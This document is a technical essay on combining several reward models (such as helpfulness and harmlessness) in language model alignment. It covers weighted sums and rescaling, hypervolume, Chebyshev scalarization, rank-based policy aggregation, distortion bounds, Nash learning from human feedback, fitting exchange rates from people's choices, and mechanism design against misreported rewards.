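Rescaling a reward doesn't change which policies are on the front, but it does change which weights select them. Suppose the best achievable scores form a quarter circle, with helpfulness and harmlessness each running from 0 to 1. A user sets the weight on helpfulness with a slider, and the rest goes to harmlessness. The table shows the policy that maximises the weighted sum, first with the original rewards and then with the harmlessness reward multiplied by ten. All scores are on the original scales.

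| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness and harmlessness, original | Helpfulness and harmlessness, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 and 0.99 | 0.01 and 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.10 and 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.97 and 0.24 | 0.37 and 0.93 |
| 90% | 0.99 and 0.11 | 0.67 and 0.74 |

After rescaling, moving the slider through its first half barely changes the policy, and the user finds a balanced policy only near 91%. Lee and colleagues' model has the same problem because its percentages are weights on raw rewards.

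Even with well-chosen scales, evenly spaced weights may not give evenly spaced policies. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) traces this to the slope of the front. A weighted sum picks the point where the slope matches the ratio of the weights. Where the front bends sharply, many different weights lead to almost the same policy. Where it is nearly straight, a small change in the weights can skip a long stretch of it.

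In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) asked a model trained for quality and safety whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The answer at equal weights was almost identical to the answer with all the weight on one reward, while weights of about 70% and 30% gave a clearly different answer. They also warn that someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may not like what weights of 75% and 25% produce.

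*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) corrects the spacing by estimating how fast the policy moves along the front as the weight changes, then choosing weights that put the policies at equal distances. But it measures distance in reward points. Multiplying the harmlessness reward by ten makes a step that mostly changes harmlessness much longer than one that mostly changes helpfulness, which shifts the "even" spacing.

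### Scoring a front by its hypervolume

Researchers usually compare whole fronts by hypervolume. With two rewards, each policy covers the rectangle between a chosen reference point and its pair of scores, and the hypervolume is the total area covered, counting overlaps once. Suppose one method produces two policies, with scores of (8, 2) and (2, 6), and another produces a single compromise at (5, 5). With the reference point at (0, 0), the two policies cover rectangles of area 16 and 12 that overlap by 4, for a hypervolume of 24. The compromise covers 25, so the second method ranks higher. With the reference point at (−5, −5), the hypervolumes are 119 and 100, so the first method ranks higher.

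Rescaling a reward is less of a problem. *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (2023) points out that it multiplies every method's hypervolume by the same constant, so the methods stay in the same order as long as the reference point is rescaled too. But *Joint Entropy Search for Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2022) observes that a nonlinear transformation of the reward can change which front has the largest hypervolume.

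Learned reward models have arbitrary zero points, so they have no natural reference point. Karouzos and Aletras add 9 to both scores and divide by 18 before measuring from zero, which amounts to a reference point of −9 for each reward. On the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, LambdaMix's hypervolume was 0.87, against 0.78 for the best alternative. The reference point hardly matters here, because for every policy from the other methods, some LambdaMix policy was better on both rewards, and that comparison doesn't depend on the rewards' units. On Olmo, a method that switches between specialists beat LambdaMix by 0.78 to 0.76, and a lead that small might disappear with a different reference point.

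Standardising the rewards during training had mixed effects on LambdaMix's hypervolume. For helpfulness and harmlessness, hypervolume rose on all four models. On maths problems with formatting instructions, it rose on two models and fell on two. On a third task, rewriting comments to hide personal details, it fell on both models tested.

### Fronts that curve inwards

Weighted sums can miss part of a front. In the example with responses A, B and C, suppose a policy must always give the same response. B is on the front, since neither A nor C beats it on both rewards. But with weights that add up to one, B's total is always 4, while the better of A and C reaches at least 4.5, so no weights select B. Das and Dennis explain that this happens wherever the front curves inwards.

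If policies can choose at random, the gap disappears, because a mix of A and C does better than B on average. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the achievable averages in such problems form a convex shape, which has no inward curves. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), Qiu, Zhang and colleagues find that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy when policies may be random, but not when they must be deterministic.

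*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that weighted sums miss parts of the front in practice, even though language models choose their words at random. Its reason is that training adjusts a network's parameters, and averaging two networks' parameters doesn't give a random choice between their responses. Many users would also prefer a reliable compromise to a random choice that scores better on average.

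Chebyshev scalarization can reach the inward-curving parts. It picks a target $z_i$ for each reward, usually the best achievable score, and makes the largest weighted shortfall as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi\; \max_i\; w_i\,\big(z_i - V_i(\pi)\big)$$

With equal weights and targets of 9, the largest shortfall is 9 for A, 5 for B and 9 for C, so the method selects B. Qiu and colleagues prefer this method because it covers the whole front and its weights give better control over the result.

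But it again depends on how the rewards are scaled, because it is the rule of minimizing the largest regret, with weights added. If harmlessness is multiplied by ten, its target becomes 90, the largest shortfalls become 90, 50 and 9, and C wins with the smallest.

The targets are another difficulty because they may have to be estimated during training. They were in *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation problems where a smoothed version of Chebyshev scalarization worked best on strongly inward-curving fronts. The benefit is less clear for language models, since the smoothed version was among the methods that lowered accuracy in Lu and Jiang's maths tests.

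### Choosing from finished behaviour

The obvious objection is that someone still has to pick a policy from the front, and a user with a slider knows even less about the reward models than the developer did.

The best reply is that people can choose between the answers that different weightings produce without knowing what a point of each reward is worth. Lee and colleagues asked their model which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed animals. With equal weights, it added advice about local laws and licences, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

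This works only if there are few enough policies to compare. Kim and colleagues look for a small set that contains a nearly optimal policy for every choice of weights. With two rewards, their algorithm tried 8 of 25 candidate weightings and kept 4 policies. With four rewards, it tried about a dozen of 14,911 and kept 5. "Nearly optimal" is measured on the weighted sum, so the rewards' scales still influence which policies are kept. But the person choosing sees the policies' responses and can ask for more policies if none of these is right.

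Judging a policy by a few responses can mislead, however. Karouzos and Aletras asked their 9-billion-parameter model about manipulation techniques in marketing. Its answer scored 10.6 for harmlessness with all the weight on harmlessness, 5.8 at equal weights, and 7.8 with all the weight on helpfulness. Over the full set of 1,354 test prompts, average harmlessness never fell as its weight rose. A user who judged by the marketing question alone would have wrongly concluded that the model was less harmless at equal weights than with all the weight on helpfulness. Rare but serious failures are even harder to spot this way, so a company that can test each policy on thousands of prompts is much better placed to choose than a user with a slider.

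If a user turns harmlessness down to zero, the harm may fall on people who had no say in the setting. Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings and restricting them where necessary. The developer then decides which part of the front to offer. This still requires judging how much harm to accept for more help, but the developer bases that judgment on what the models do.

Whoever chooses a policy should save it along with the slider setting. Researchers can use such choices to estimate the weights a person would accept, but those weights apply only to a particular pair of reward models. If the developer retrains the harmlessness model with more careful labellers, the old setting may produce a different policy, and someone will have to compare the responses again.

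## Using only the rankings

Someone still has to choose a policy from a Pareto front. A rule that uses only each reward's ranking of the policies can make that choice without an exchange rate between rewards, and rescaling a reward never changes the result. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) argue for such rules in *Policy Aggregation*, which considers several people who have their own reward functions but must share one policy. People's behavior reveals each reward function only up to shift and scale, so a sum of their rewards depends on scales that nobody can observe. The same argument applies when the rewards represent criteria instead of people.

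One alternative is a vote in which each reward ranks all the policies. Under the Borda count, for example, a policy earns a point from each reward for every policy ranked below it, and the policy with the most points wins. But even a small problem has far too many policies to list, and randomized policies form a continuum.

### Measuring rank by volume

Alamdari and colleagues replace counting with volume.

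1. Describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. A policy's average reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies.
2. Collect every achievable set of frequencies. Together they form a solid with flat faces, called the state-action occupancy polytope, and each point in it represents a policy.
3. For each reward, measure what share of the solid's volume consists of policies that score no higher than the one in question. This share is the policy's rank on that reward.
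4. Apply a voting rule to the ranks.

In symbols, the rank of policy $\pi$ on reward $i$ is

$$F_i(\pi) = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\{\pi' : V_i(\pi') \le V_i(\pi)\}}{\mathrm{vol}\{\text{all policies}\}}.$$

Replacing $r_i$ with $a_i r_i + b_i$, where $a_i$ is positive, leaves the set in the numerator unchanged, and so the rank too.

With one prompt and three responses, the solid is a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always gives one of the three responses. In the wasps' nest example, responses A, B and C score 6, 3 and 1 for helpfulness and 0, 2 and 3 for harmlessness. The ranks are as follows.

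| Policy | Rank on helpfulness | Rank on harmlessness | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Always B | 40% | 67% | 1.07 |
| Always C | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| A 11% of the time, B 89% | 53% | 53% | 1.05 |

The volume version of the Borda count picks the policy with the largest sum of ranks, which here always gives B. Max-quantile fairness picks the policy whose lowest rank is highest, which is the mixture in the last row. Approval voting picks the policy that clears a chosen threshold on the most rewards. The mixture clears a 50% threshold on both rewards, but no policy can clear 60% on both. Tripling the harmlessness scores changes nothing in this table, whereas under a weighted sum it turned A from the most common answer into a rare one.

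### A guarantee for everyone

Max-quantile fairness guarantees a policy that ranks at or above the $1/e$ quantile (about 37%) for every person, no matter how many people there are.

The proof uses the solid's centre of mass, which is the average of all the policies. Branko Grünbaum showed in 1960 that any flat cut through the centre of mass of such a solid leaves at least $1/e$ (about 37%) of the volume on each side. For each person, the policies no better than the central one lie on one side of such a cut, so everybody ranks the central policy at least as high as about 37% of the policies.

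No higher figure holds in general. Suppose there are ten responses and each of ten people objects to a different one. Any policy gives at least one response a tenth of the time or more. For the person who objects to that response, only $0.9^9$, or 39%, of policies are that bad or worse, and with more people and responses the figure falls towards 37%. (The published proof has each person favour a different response, which gives a figure near 63%. Reversing the rewards repairs it.)

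The central policy is a poor choice because it ignores everyone's preferences. Alamdari and colleagues therefore search for the highest rank that everyone can reach under the same policy. They guess a rank, work out the average reward each person needs to reach it, and check whether any policy meets all these requirements. If one does, they raise the guess; otherwise, they lower it. The check is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

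### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who looks after five warehouses and can check at most one at a time. An unchecked warehouse can go from normal to risky, and from risky to an incident. Each person cares about certain warehouses and loses between 100 and 250 points for an incident at one of them. They multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor, which could range from 0.25 to 5 when there were five people.

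The table gives the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone does equally well and rises as results become less equal. It also gives the geometric mean of people's results, which is zero if anyone gets nothing. In the first version, each of five people cares about a different warehouse. In the second, each of ten people cares about a random selection of them.

| Rule | Gini index, five people | Geometric mean, five people | Gini index, ten people | Geometric mean, ten people |
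|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Egalitarian (leximin) | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval, 90% bar | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The plain sum almost ignored one person. With five people, leximin did better but was still quite unequal, and with ten it did no better than the plain sum. All the rewards here are penalties, so a larger factor makes a person look worse off, and leximin gives that person priority.

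The comparison puts the sum and leximin at a disadvantage. Before measuring inequality, Alamdari and colleagues rescaled each person's results to run from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, as Lockhart's rule does for moral theories, but the sum and leximin had to work with the unscaled rewards. The experiment shows that random scales harm these two rules, but not that volume works better than equalising the ranges first. I expect that leximin on the rescaled results would give outcomes about as equal as max-quantile's.

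### Volume is also a choice

Ranking by volume counts every part of the solid equally, but the solid's shape depends on how we list the responses. Suppose the wasps' nest prompt has a fourth response that merely rewords C and gets the same scores. Always giving B now ranks 64% on helpfulness and 44% on harmlessness, because more of the possible policies recommend a professional. The max-quantile policy changes from B mixed with 11% A to B mixed with 13% C, so adding a paraphrase removes A, the dangerous method, from the model's answers. Equal variance had the same problem in the example of a form that people could sign in different inks.

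Halpern and colleagues address a similar problem with duplicates in reward learning by giving less weight to responses that have many close neighbours, though someone has to decide what counts as close.

The difficulty is much worse for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. So nearly all the volume consists of policies that mostly write gibberish, and any two sensible policies would both rank close to 100% on helpfulness. We could count only policies near the reference policy, but we would then have to choose how near, and that choice would also affect the ranks.

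Some of the rules are also hard to compute. Alamdari and colleagues prove that approval voting is NP-hard when the approval threshold is above 87.5%, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They suspect the same of the Borda count. In the warehouse problem, with 243 states and six actions, they estimated the ranks from 500,000 random policies, which took up to two hours with 20 parallel processes. They say that problems with more than thousands of states and actions will need better algorithms.

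### Ranking the sampled responses

A developer can rank only the responses sampled for each prompt, rather than work with the space of policies. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) do this with a single reward model in *GOPO*. They sample eight responses, give the best an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and space the others evenly between. They reason that reward models learn from comparisons, so the models' rankings deserve more trust than the sizes of the gaps between their scores.

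The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On summarising posts, the largest model, when trained with rankings, reached GRPO's final validation reward by step 100. A language model judge preferred its summaries from that step to the finished GRPO model's 52% of the time. Some of this speed may come from larger updates. With eight responses, the average squared advantage is 1.71 times its value under GRPO, so ranking also works a bit like a higher learning rate.

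With several rewards, a developer could rank the responses on each reward, compute advantages from the ranks, and add them, which amounts to a Borda count among the samples. The result would not depend on any reward's shift or scale. But this method would treat a 0.01 difference in harmlessness between two answers about soup the same as a difference of several points between two answers about poison. The order of two responses could also depend on which other responses the model sampled, and Arrow's theorem implies that no reasonable rule based on rankings avoids all such problems.

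### How much the strength of a preference matters

*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) gives an example where rewards and comparisons lead to different winners. One agent has a weight of 25% and prefers response A to B by 6 points. Two others share the remaining 75% and each prefer B by 1 point. The weighted sum of rewards favours A, by 1.5 to 0.75, while the comparisons favour B.

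Suppose we use only the probability that each agent picks one response over the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first agent picks A 99.8% of the time, and the others pick B 73% of the time. Measured from an even split, A's weighted support is $0.25 \times 0.498 = 0.12$ and B's is $0.75 \times 0.23 = 0.17$, so B wins. Because these probabilities can't exceed 100%, raising the first agent's lead from 6 points to 6,000 would hardly increase its influence.

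The cap prevents a mistake if the 6 points came from an overtrained reward model, but it causes one if they reflect a real difference, such as when A avoids a serious injury and B is only slightly better written.

Choice probabilities don't fully remove the scale either. If the other two agents were half as consistent, they would pick B only 62% of the time, and A would win. A rule that uses only rankings would count each agent's preference as a full vote, however narrow.

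### Distortion

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how far a developer who wants to maximise people's average utility can fall short when they see only comparisons. They assume that each user values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the same consistency $\lambda$ for everyone. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the achievable average utility.

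Some distortion is unavoidable, even with unlimited data, if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose users choose the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time, which makes $\lambda$ about 4.6. Suppose also that 19% of users value response A at 1 and all others at 0, while 81% value A at 0 and all others at 0.1. The first group picks A 99% of the time and the second picks it 39% of the time, so A wins half its comparisons overall, as does every other response. The data therefore don't distinguish A from the other responses, even though its average utility is 0.19 and theirs is 0.08. If there are many responses, a developer will almost certainly fail to choose A.

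For any method, the worst case is at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{4\sigma(\lambda) - 2},$$

which is 2.34 when $\lambda$ is 4.6 and close to $\lambda/2$ when $\lambda$ is large. The loss comes from the bend in the logistic curve. If choice probabilities rose in a straight line with the difference in utility, average win rates would reveal average utilities exactly. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each person can reveal much more, under some conditions on what people's preferences look like.

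The standard procedure of fitting one reward model to everyone's choices and then maximising it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These are its bounds for large $\lambda$, next to those of the method that does best:

| Method | Policy can move freely | Policy must stay near the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning from human feedback | about $\lambda/2$ | about $\lambda/2$ |
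| RLHF | between about $\lambda$ and $\lambda^2/4$ | can grow exponentially with $\lambda$, or have no limit |

RLHF does badly when the developer collects comparisons for one set of responses and the policy has to choose from another. When people disagree, the fitted reward ranks responses by how often each beats a randomly drawn competitor, which is a form of the Borda count. Suppose 96% of users value responses A, B and C at 0.22, 0 and 1, and the other 4% value them at 0, 1 and 0. If nearly all comparisons involve C, the rewards of A and B depend on how often each beats C. A beats C 4.6% of the time and B does 4.9%, so B gets the higher reward. If the reference policy almost never writes C, training mostly shifts probability from A to B, although A's average utility is five times as high.

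### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback skips the reward model and uses the win rates directly. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy can beat more than half the time:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a random user prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. Developers approximate the solution by training the model against versions of itself. In the last example, A beats B 70% of the time, so this method favours A no matter how rarely the developer compared the two.

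If one response beats every other by a majority and the policy can move freely, the method always gives that response. If majorities run in a cycle, it mixes the responses, as a good rock-paper-scissors player mixes moves. Exact duplicates don't affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can, however close they are. If a developer still needs a reward and fits one to the majority results, it may rank a response above one that everybody prefers when it must be a linear function of fixed features, as Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*.

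The distortion bound has a short proof. Let $U$ be the average utility of the Nash policy and $U^*$ the best achievable. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with the best policy. Gölz and colleagues also show that, for utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma\big(\lambda(u-v)\big) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\lambda}{4}\,u - \big(\sigma(\lambda)-\tfrac12\big)\,v.$$

Averaging over users and responses gives $0 \le \frac{\lambda}{4}U - (\sigma(\lambda)-\frac12)U^*$, so $U^*/U$ is at most $\lambda/(4\sigma(\lambda)-2)$. This equals the lower bound for any method.

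This guarantee protects users on average, but not any particular user. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend it to groups chosen in advance, which may overlap, by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

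### The common scale behind the guarantee

Nash learning uses only win rates, but its guarantee is about average utility, which requires a common scale. Gölz and colleagues and Brodkey and colleagues both get this scale by assuming that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same $\lambda$. The common scale comes mostly from the shared $\lambda$, which implies that two people who choose equally reliably between two responses care equally about the difference. This is Edgeworth's proposal to treat just noticeable differences as equal. For reward models, a shared $\lambda$ would mean that labellers of helpfulness and harmlessness make equally many mistakes about equally important differences.

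Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on where zero is set. Average utilities of 0.19 and 0.08 differ by a factor of more than 2, but adding 1 to both reduces the factor to 1.1.

Without a shared $\lambda$, even the best response can change. In the example where every response wins half its comparisons, suppose the 81% are only a quarter as consistent as the 19%. The 81% would then value the other responses at 0.4 instead of 0.1, given the same choices. Those responses would average 0.32 while A still averages 0.19, so A goes from best to worst.

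## Measuring the exchange rate between rewards

The rules so far work around a missing exchange rate, which may be missing only because nobody collected the data to measure it. Labellers who judge only helpfulness or only harmlessness never reveal how they would trade one for the other. Asking users for weights doesn't help much either. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that it's hard to tell what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would imply. But most people can compare a frank answer with a cautious one and say which they prefer overall.

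### Choices between whole responses

Suppose a developer already has the two reward models, and people choose between whole responses to the same prompt. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model for a weighted sum of the rewards, then

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(w_1\,\Delta r_1 + w_2\,\Delta r_2\big),$$

where $\Delta r_i$ is the difference between the two responses on reward $i$. The developer looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

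Doubling all the harmlessness scores halves the fitted weight $w_2$, because halving the weight keeps every prediction the same. The choices determine the product $w_2 r_2$, which is the only harmlessness term in the weighted sum, so the unknown scale of $r_2$ does not affect the sum.

The consistency of the original labellers drops out too. As before, each reward is $\lambda_i u_i$ plus a constant, where $u_i$ is the real quality and $\lambda_i$ the labellers' consistency. Let $\theta_i$ be the value that people place on quality $i$ when they choose overall, and $\lambda_0$ their consistency in doing so. The fitted weight is then $w_i = \lambda_0\theta_i/\lambda_i$, and the total is

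$$w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 = \lambda_0\,(\theta_1 u_1 + \theta_2 u_2) + \text{constant}.$$

Only $\lambda_0$ remains, and it multiplies both terms equally, so a change in $\beta$ can cancel it.

In the wasps' nest example, A, B and C score 6, 3 and 1 for helpfulness and 0, 2 and 3 for harmlessness. Suppose people choose B over A 73% of the time and B over C 62% of the time. These percentages correspond to B's total score leading A's by 1 and C's by 0.5, so $2w_2 - 3w_1 = 1$ and $2w_1 - w_2 = 0.5$. Solving these gives a helpfulness weight of $w_1 = 2$ and a harmlessness weight of $w_2 = 3.5$, so a point of harmlessness is worth 1.75 points of helpfulness. If more careful labellers triple the harmlessness scores, the fitted $w_2$ falls to 1.17 and all three totals stay the same.

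The pairs have to offer different trade-offs, because if every pair exchanged two points of helpfulness for one of harmlessness, the choices would determine only $2w_1 - w_2$. This method provides unit comparability but not level comparability, since the zero points remain unknown.

### Learning the weights during training

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) calls this the "dual" problem, because the developer knows the objectives and uses comparisons to find the user's weights. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) did this while training simulated agents. Their method starts with many possible weightings, shows an expert two examples of the agent's current behaviour, and raises the probability of the weightings that fit the expert's choice. It then trains the agent on the average weighting and repeats the process.

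In one test, the agent could escort six lost people to safety or spend time at a fire extinguisher. A simulated expert always preferred saving more people and used time at the extinguisher only to break ties. After 10 of the expert's answers, the agent reliably saved everyone, and after 25 it closely matched the expert's preferences. No exchange rate exactly describes an expert who would never trade a life for any amount of time, but episodes lasted only 75 steps, so a large enough weight on saving people had the same effect.

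Peschl and colleagues still normalised the rewards. They capped the size of the weights, so if the reward values had been very large, a single answer could have ruled out most of the possible weightings. Scale can matter a lot with only 25 answers, though it matters less as answers accumulate.

### Why not train one reward model on overall choices?

If people can judge whole responses, a developer could train a single reward model on those judgments instead of combining several. The best reason to combine them is that fitting a few weights takes much less data than training a reward model.

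*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this on 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 datasets. For each pair, 21 language models picked an overall winner and compared the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. For each dataset, the researchers fitted one weight per attribute to reference labels, which came from people, other AI systems or benchmark criteria. On pairs held back from the fitting, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 models improved. The average gain was 3.99 points without one dataset that was unusually easy to predict.

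They also compared reweighting with fine-tuning, which adjusts the judging model itself. The table shows each method's agreement with the reference labels, given either 256 labels per dataset or all the training labels.

| Judge | Original | Fine-tuned, 256 | Reweighted, 256 | Fine-tuned, all | Reweighted, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 65.7% | 67.8% | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 71.6% |
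| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 68.5% | 72.0% |

Reweighting always beat fine-tuning when there were few labels, but with all the labels, fine-tuning did better for three of the four judges, probably because a weighted sum of fixed attributes can't express everything people care about. The attribute judgments recorded only which response had more of an attribute, so the experiment had no learned reward scales to reconcile. The results still suggest that a developer with good reward models for each property could measure a useful exchange rate with a few hundred choices.

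### Whose exchange rate, and for which prompts?

The exchange rates varied a lot between judges. When Cao and colleagues fitted weights to each judge's choices, two halves of the data gave nearly the same weights for the same judge (reliability 0.91 to 0.99), but the average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61. One version of Google's Gemma weighted instruction-following more than correctness, and another weighted empathy more than correctness.

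Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. On 21 cases selected for disagreement, seven human raters had 93% agreement on attributes and 58% on the winner. So better labels for each attribute won't necessarily settle how to weigh the attributes, and a developer still has to decide whose choices to use.

The fitted weights also depend on the dataset. Longer answers tended to be preferred in one dataset and rejected in another, so a single weight on length, fitted to both, could be wrong for each. A developer can fit separate weights for different kinds of prompts, but each set of weights then needs its own data. People may also overlook a difference between the responses they compare. If few of them realise that response A's method for removing the wasps is dangerous, they will choose A too often, and the fitted weight on harmlessness will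 be too low.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises the deeper objection that people often construct their preferences in context, from reasons and values, and may have no settled way of weighing one value against another. Someone forced to choose between honesty and kindness will still pick an answer, and a logistic fit to such choices will still return an exchange rate. The paper accepts learning a reward for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trade-offs. I think the objection is a good reason to check whether the fitted weights predict choices on new kinds of prompts, but not to give up on measuring them, since a developer who adds two rewards uses some exchange rate anyway.

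Training can also move the model away from the responses that people judged. In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) trained a model to write peer reviews of scientific papers, using nine scores with weights fitted to people's votes on whole reviews. One score, METEOR, measures how closely a review's wording matches the paper. It rarely rose much above 0.1, and its fitted weight was 19.09, compared with 0.47 in a version with scaling. They then adjusted the weights to add up to nine, which gave METEOR a weight of 8.67.

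The trained model's reviews were too long and repetitive, and Taechoyotin and Acuna preferred those of a model trained with equal weights. They had only 130 samples, so the weights may have been inaccurate. But even an accurate weight could have failed, because a close match with the paper may show that an ordinary reviewer has read it, whereas a model can raise the score by repeating the paper at length. *MORAL* reduces this problem by collecting feedback on the agent's current behaviour throughout training.

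### Anchors and preference strength

Developers can also ask whether a single response is good enough. Fang and colleagues use two such questions, each with its own threshold, for example whether a response is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. They assume that judgments of a response's quality follow a normal distribution with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the chances of clearing the thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ converts each chance into standard deviations, then

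$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1.$$

Suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "excellent" are 0 and 1. If 69% of people find a response acceptable and 31% find it excellent, its mean score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 84% and 16%, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is 0.5, so people disagree less about the response. Comparisons alone can't determine the mean or the standard deviation.

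Anchors make scores on different prompts comparable if "acceptable" means the same thing on each. They could also supply the zero points that max-min and the Nash product need. But to compare helpfulness with harmlessness, a developer has to choose an exchange rate in advance by assuming that going from acceptable to excellent is worth the same on both.

Fang and colleagues built their anchor labels from the scores of other reward models or language model judges, and placed the thresholds at fixed percentiles of those scores. If a developer did this separately for each reward, the unit would depend on how widely the sampled responses vary, as it does when standardising.

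Researchers can also record how strongly people prefer one response to another. *ResponseRank* ranks comparisons by signs of strength, such as how quickly the annotator answered, and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger gaps. It can rank each annotator's comparisons separately, because the same answering time may mean something different for a slow reader than for a fast one.

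On MultiPref, using agreement between annotators to estimate preference strength raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be chance, and response times worked poorly. Better information about strength makes the relative gaps within one reward more accurate, but it doesn't show how a strong preference about helpfulness compares with a strong preference about harmlessness unless the same people rank both kinds together.

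### A common unit for different people

When the rewards stand for different people, a judge can still choose between a whole response that suits Ana and one that suits Ben, but the weights fitted to those choices describe how much the judge cares about each of them, not how much each has at stake. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, avoid this problem by learning a separate reward from each teacher and training a set of policies with different weights, without ever learning the weights between teachers from feedback.

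Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a common unit outside anybody's opinion. They define it by a family of changes $\varphi_t$ that raise everyone's utility by the same amount from any starting point $x$:

$$u^s(\varphi_t(x)) = u^s(x) + t \quad \text{for every person } s.$$

In the simplest case, $\varphi_t$ gives each person $t$ more dollars, which raises everyone's utility by $t$. They prove that a planner has to add up the utilities if the planner relies only on differences measured in such a unit, treats people alike and accepts Arrow's other conditions.

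For example, suppose fixing a chatbot's factual errors raises one group's average reward by 2 points and another's by 0.5. If we use this improvement as the unit for both rewards, one point of the second group's reward is worth four of the first's. Rescaling either reward doesn't change how the groups' gains compare, because the gain from fixing the errors is rescaled by the same factor. But if better formatting raises both rewards by 1 point and we use that as the unit instead, a point of one reward is worth a point of the other.

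Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that many units are often possible, and that choosing between them takes further economic or moral judgment. They show that several familiar rules differ only in this choice. Suppose everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes of a lottery. If the unit is a shift of probability from the worst outcome to the best, everyone's utility has the same range. If the unit is instead a change that multiplies everyone's gain over the worst outcome by the same factor, adding the utilities gives the Nash product.

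No unit exists if every gain for one person is a loss for another, because no change can then raise both utilities. When a unit does exist, Caradonna and Raines claim only that a planner can consistently treat everyone as benefiting equally from it, not that they actually do.

### The incentive to exaggerate

People who know that their reported rewards will affect training also have a reason to distort them. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a company that trains one model for several groups by maximising the sum of their reported rewards, minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy. A group that gives every response a positive value, but doesn't value them all equally, can get a better result by misreporting its rewards than by reporting them truthfully, whatever the other groups report.

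Suppose one group values responses A and B at 1 and 0.6, and another values them at 0.6 and 1. The reference policy gives each response half the time, and $\beta = 0.2$. If both groups are honest, A and B have equal total reward and the policy doesn't change, so each group gets 0.8 on average. If the first group claims to value B at 0, the policy gives A 95% of the time. The first group's true average rises to 0.98 and the second's falls to 0.62.

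Sun and colleagues remove this incentive with a version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, an auction rule that makes each participant pay for the loss it causes the others. Here the loss also includes any increase in the penalty for leaving the reference policy. The first group would pay about 0.09 if it were honest, leaving it with 0.71, and 0.37 if it exaggerated, leaving it with 0.61. Under this rule, honesty is its best choice. Honest reporting also gave the best result in every setting in tests with Llama 2 and rewards for harmlessness and humour.

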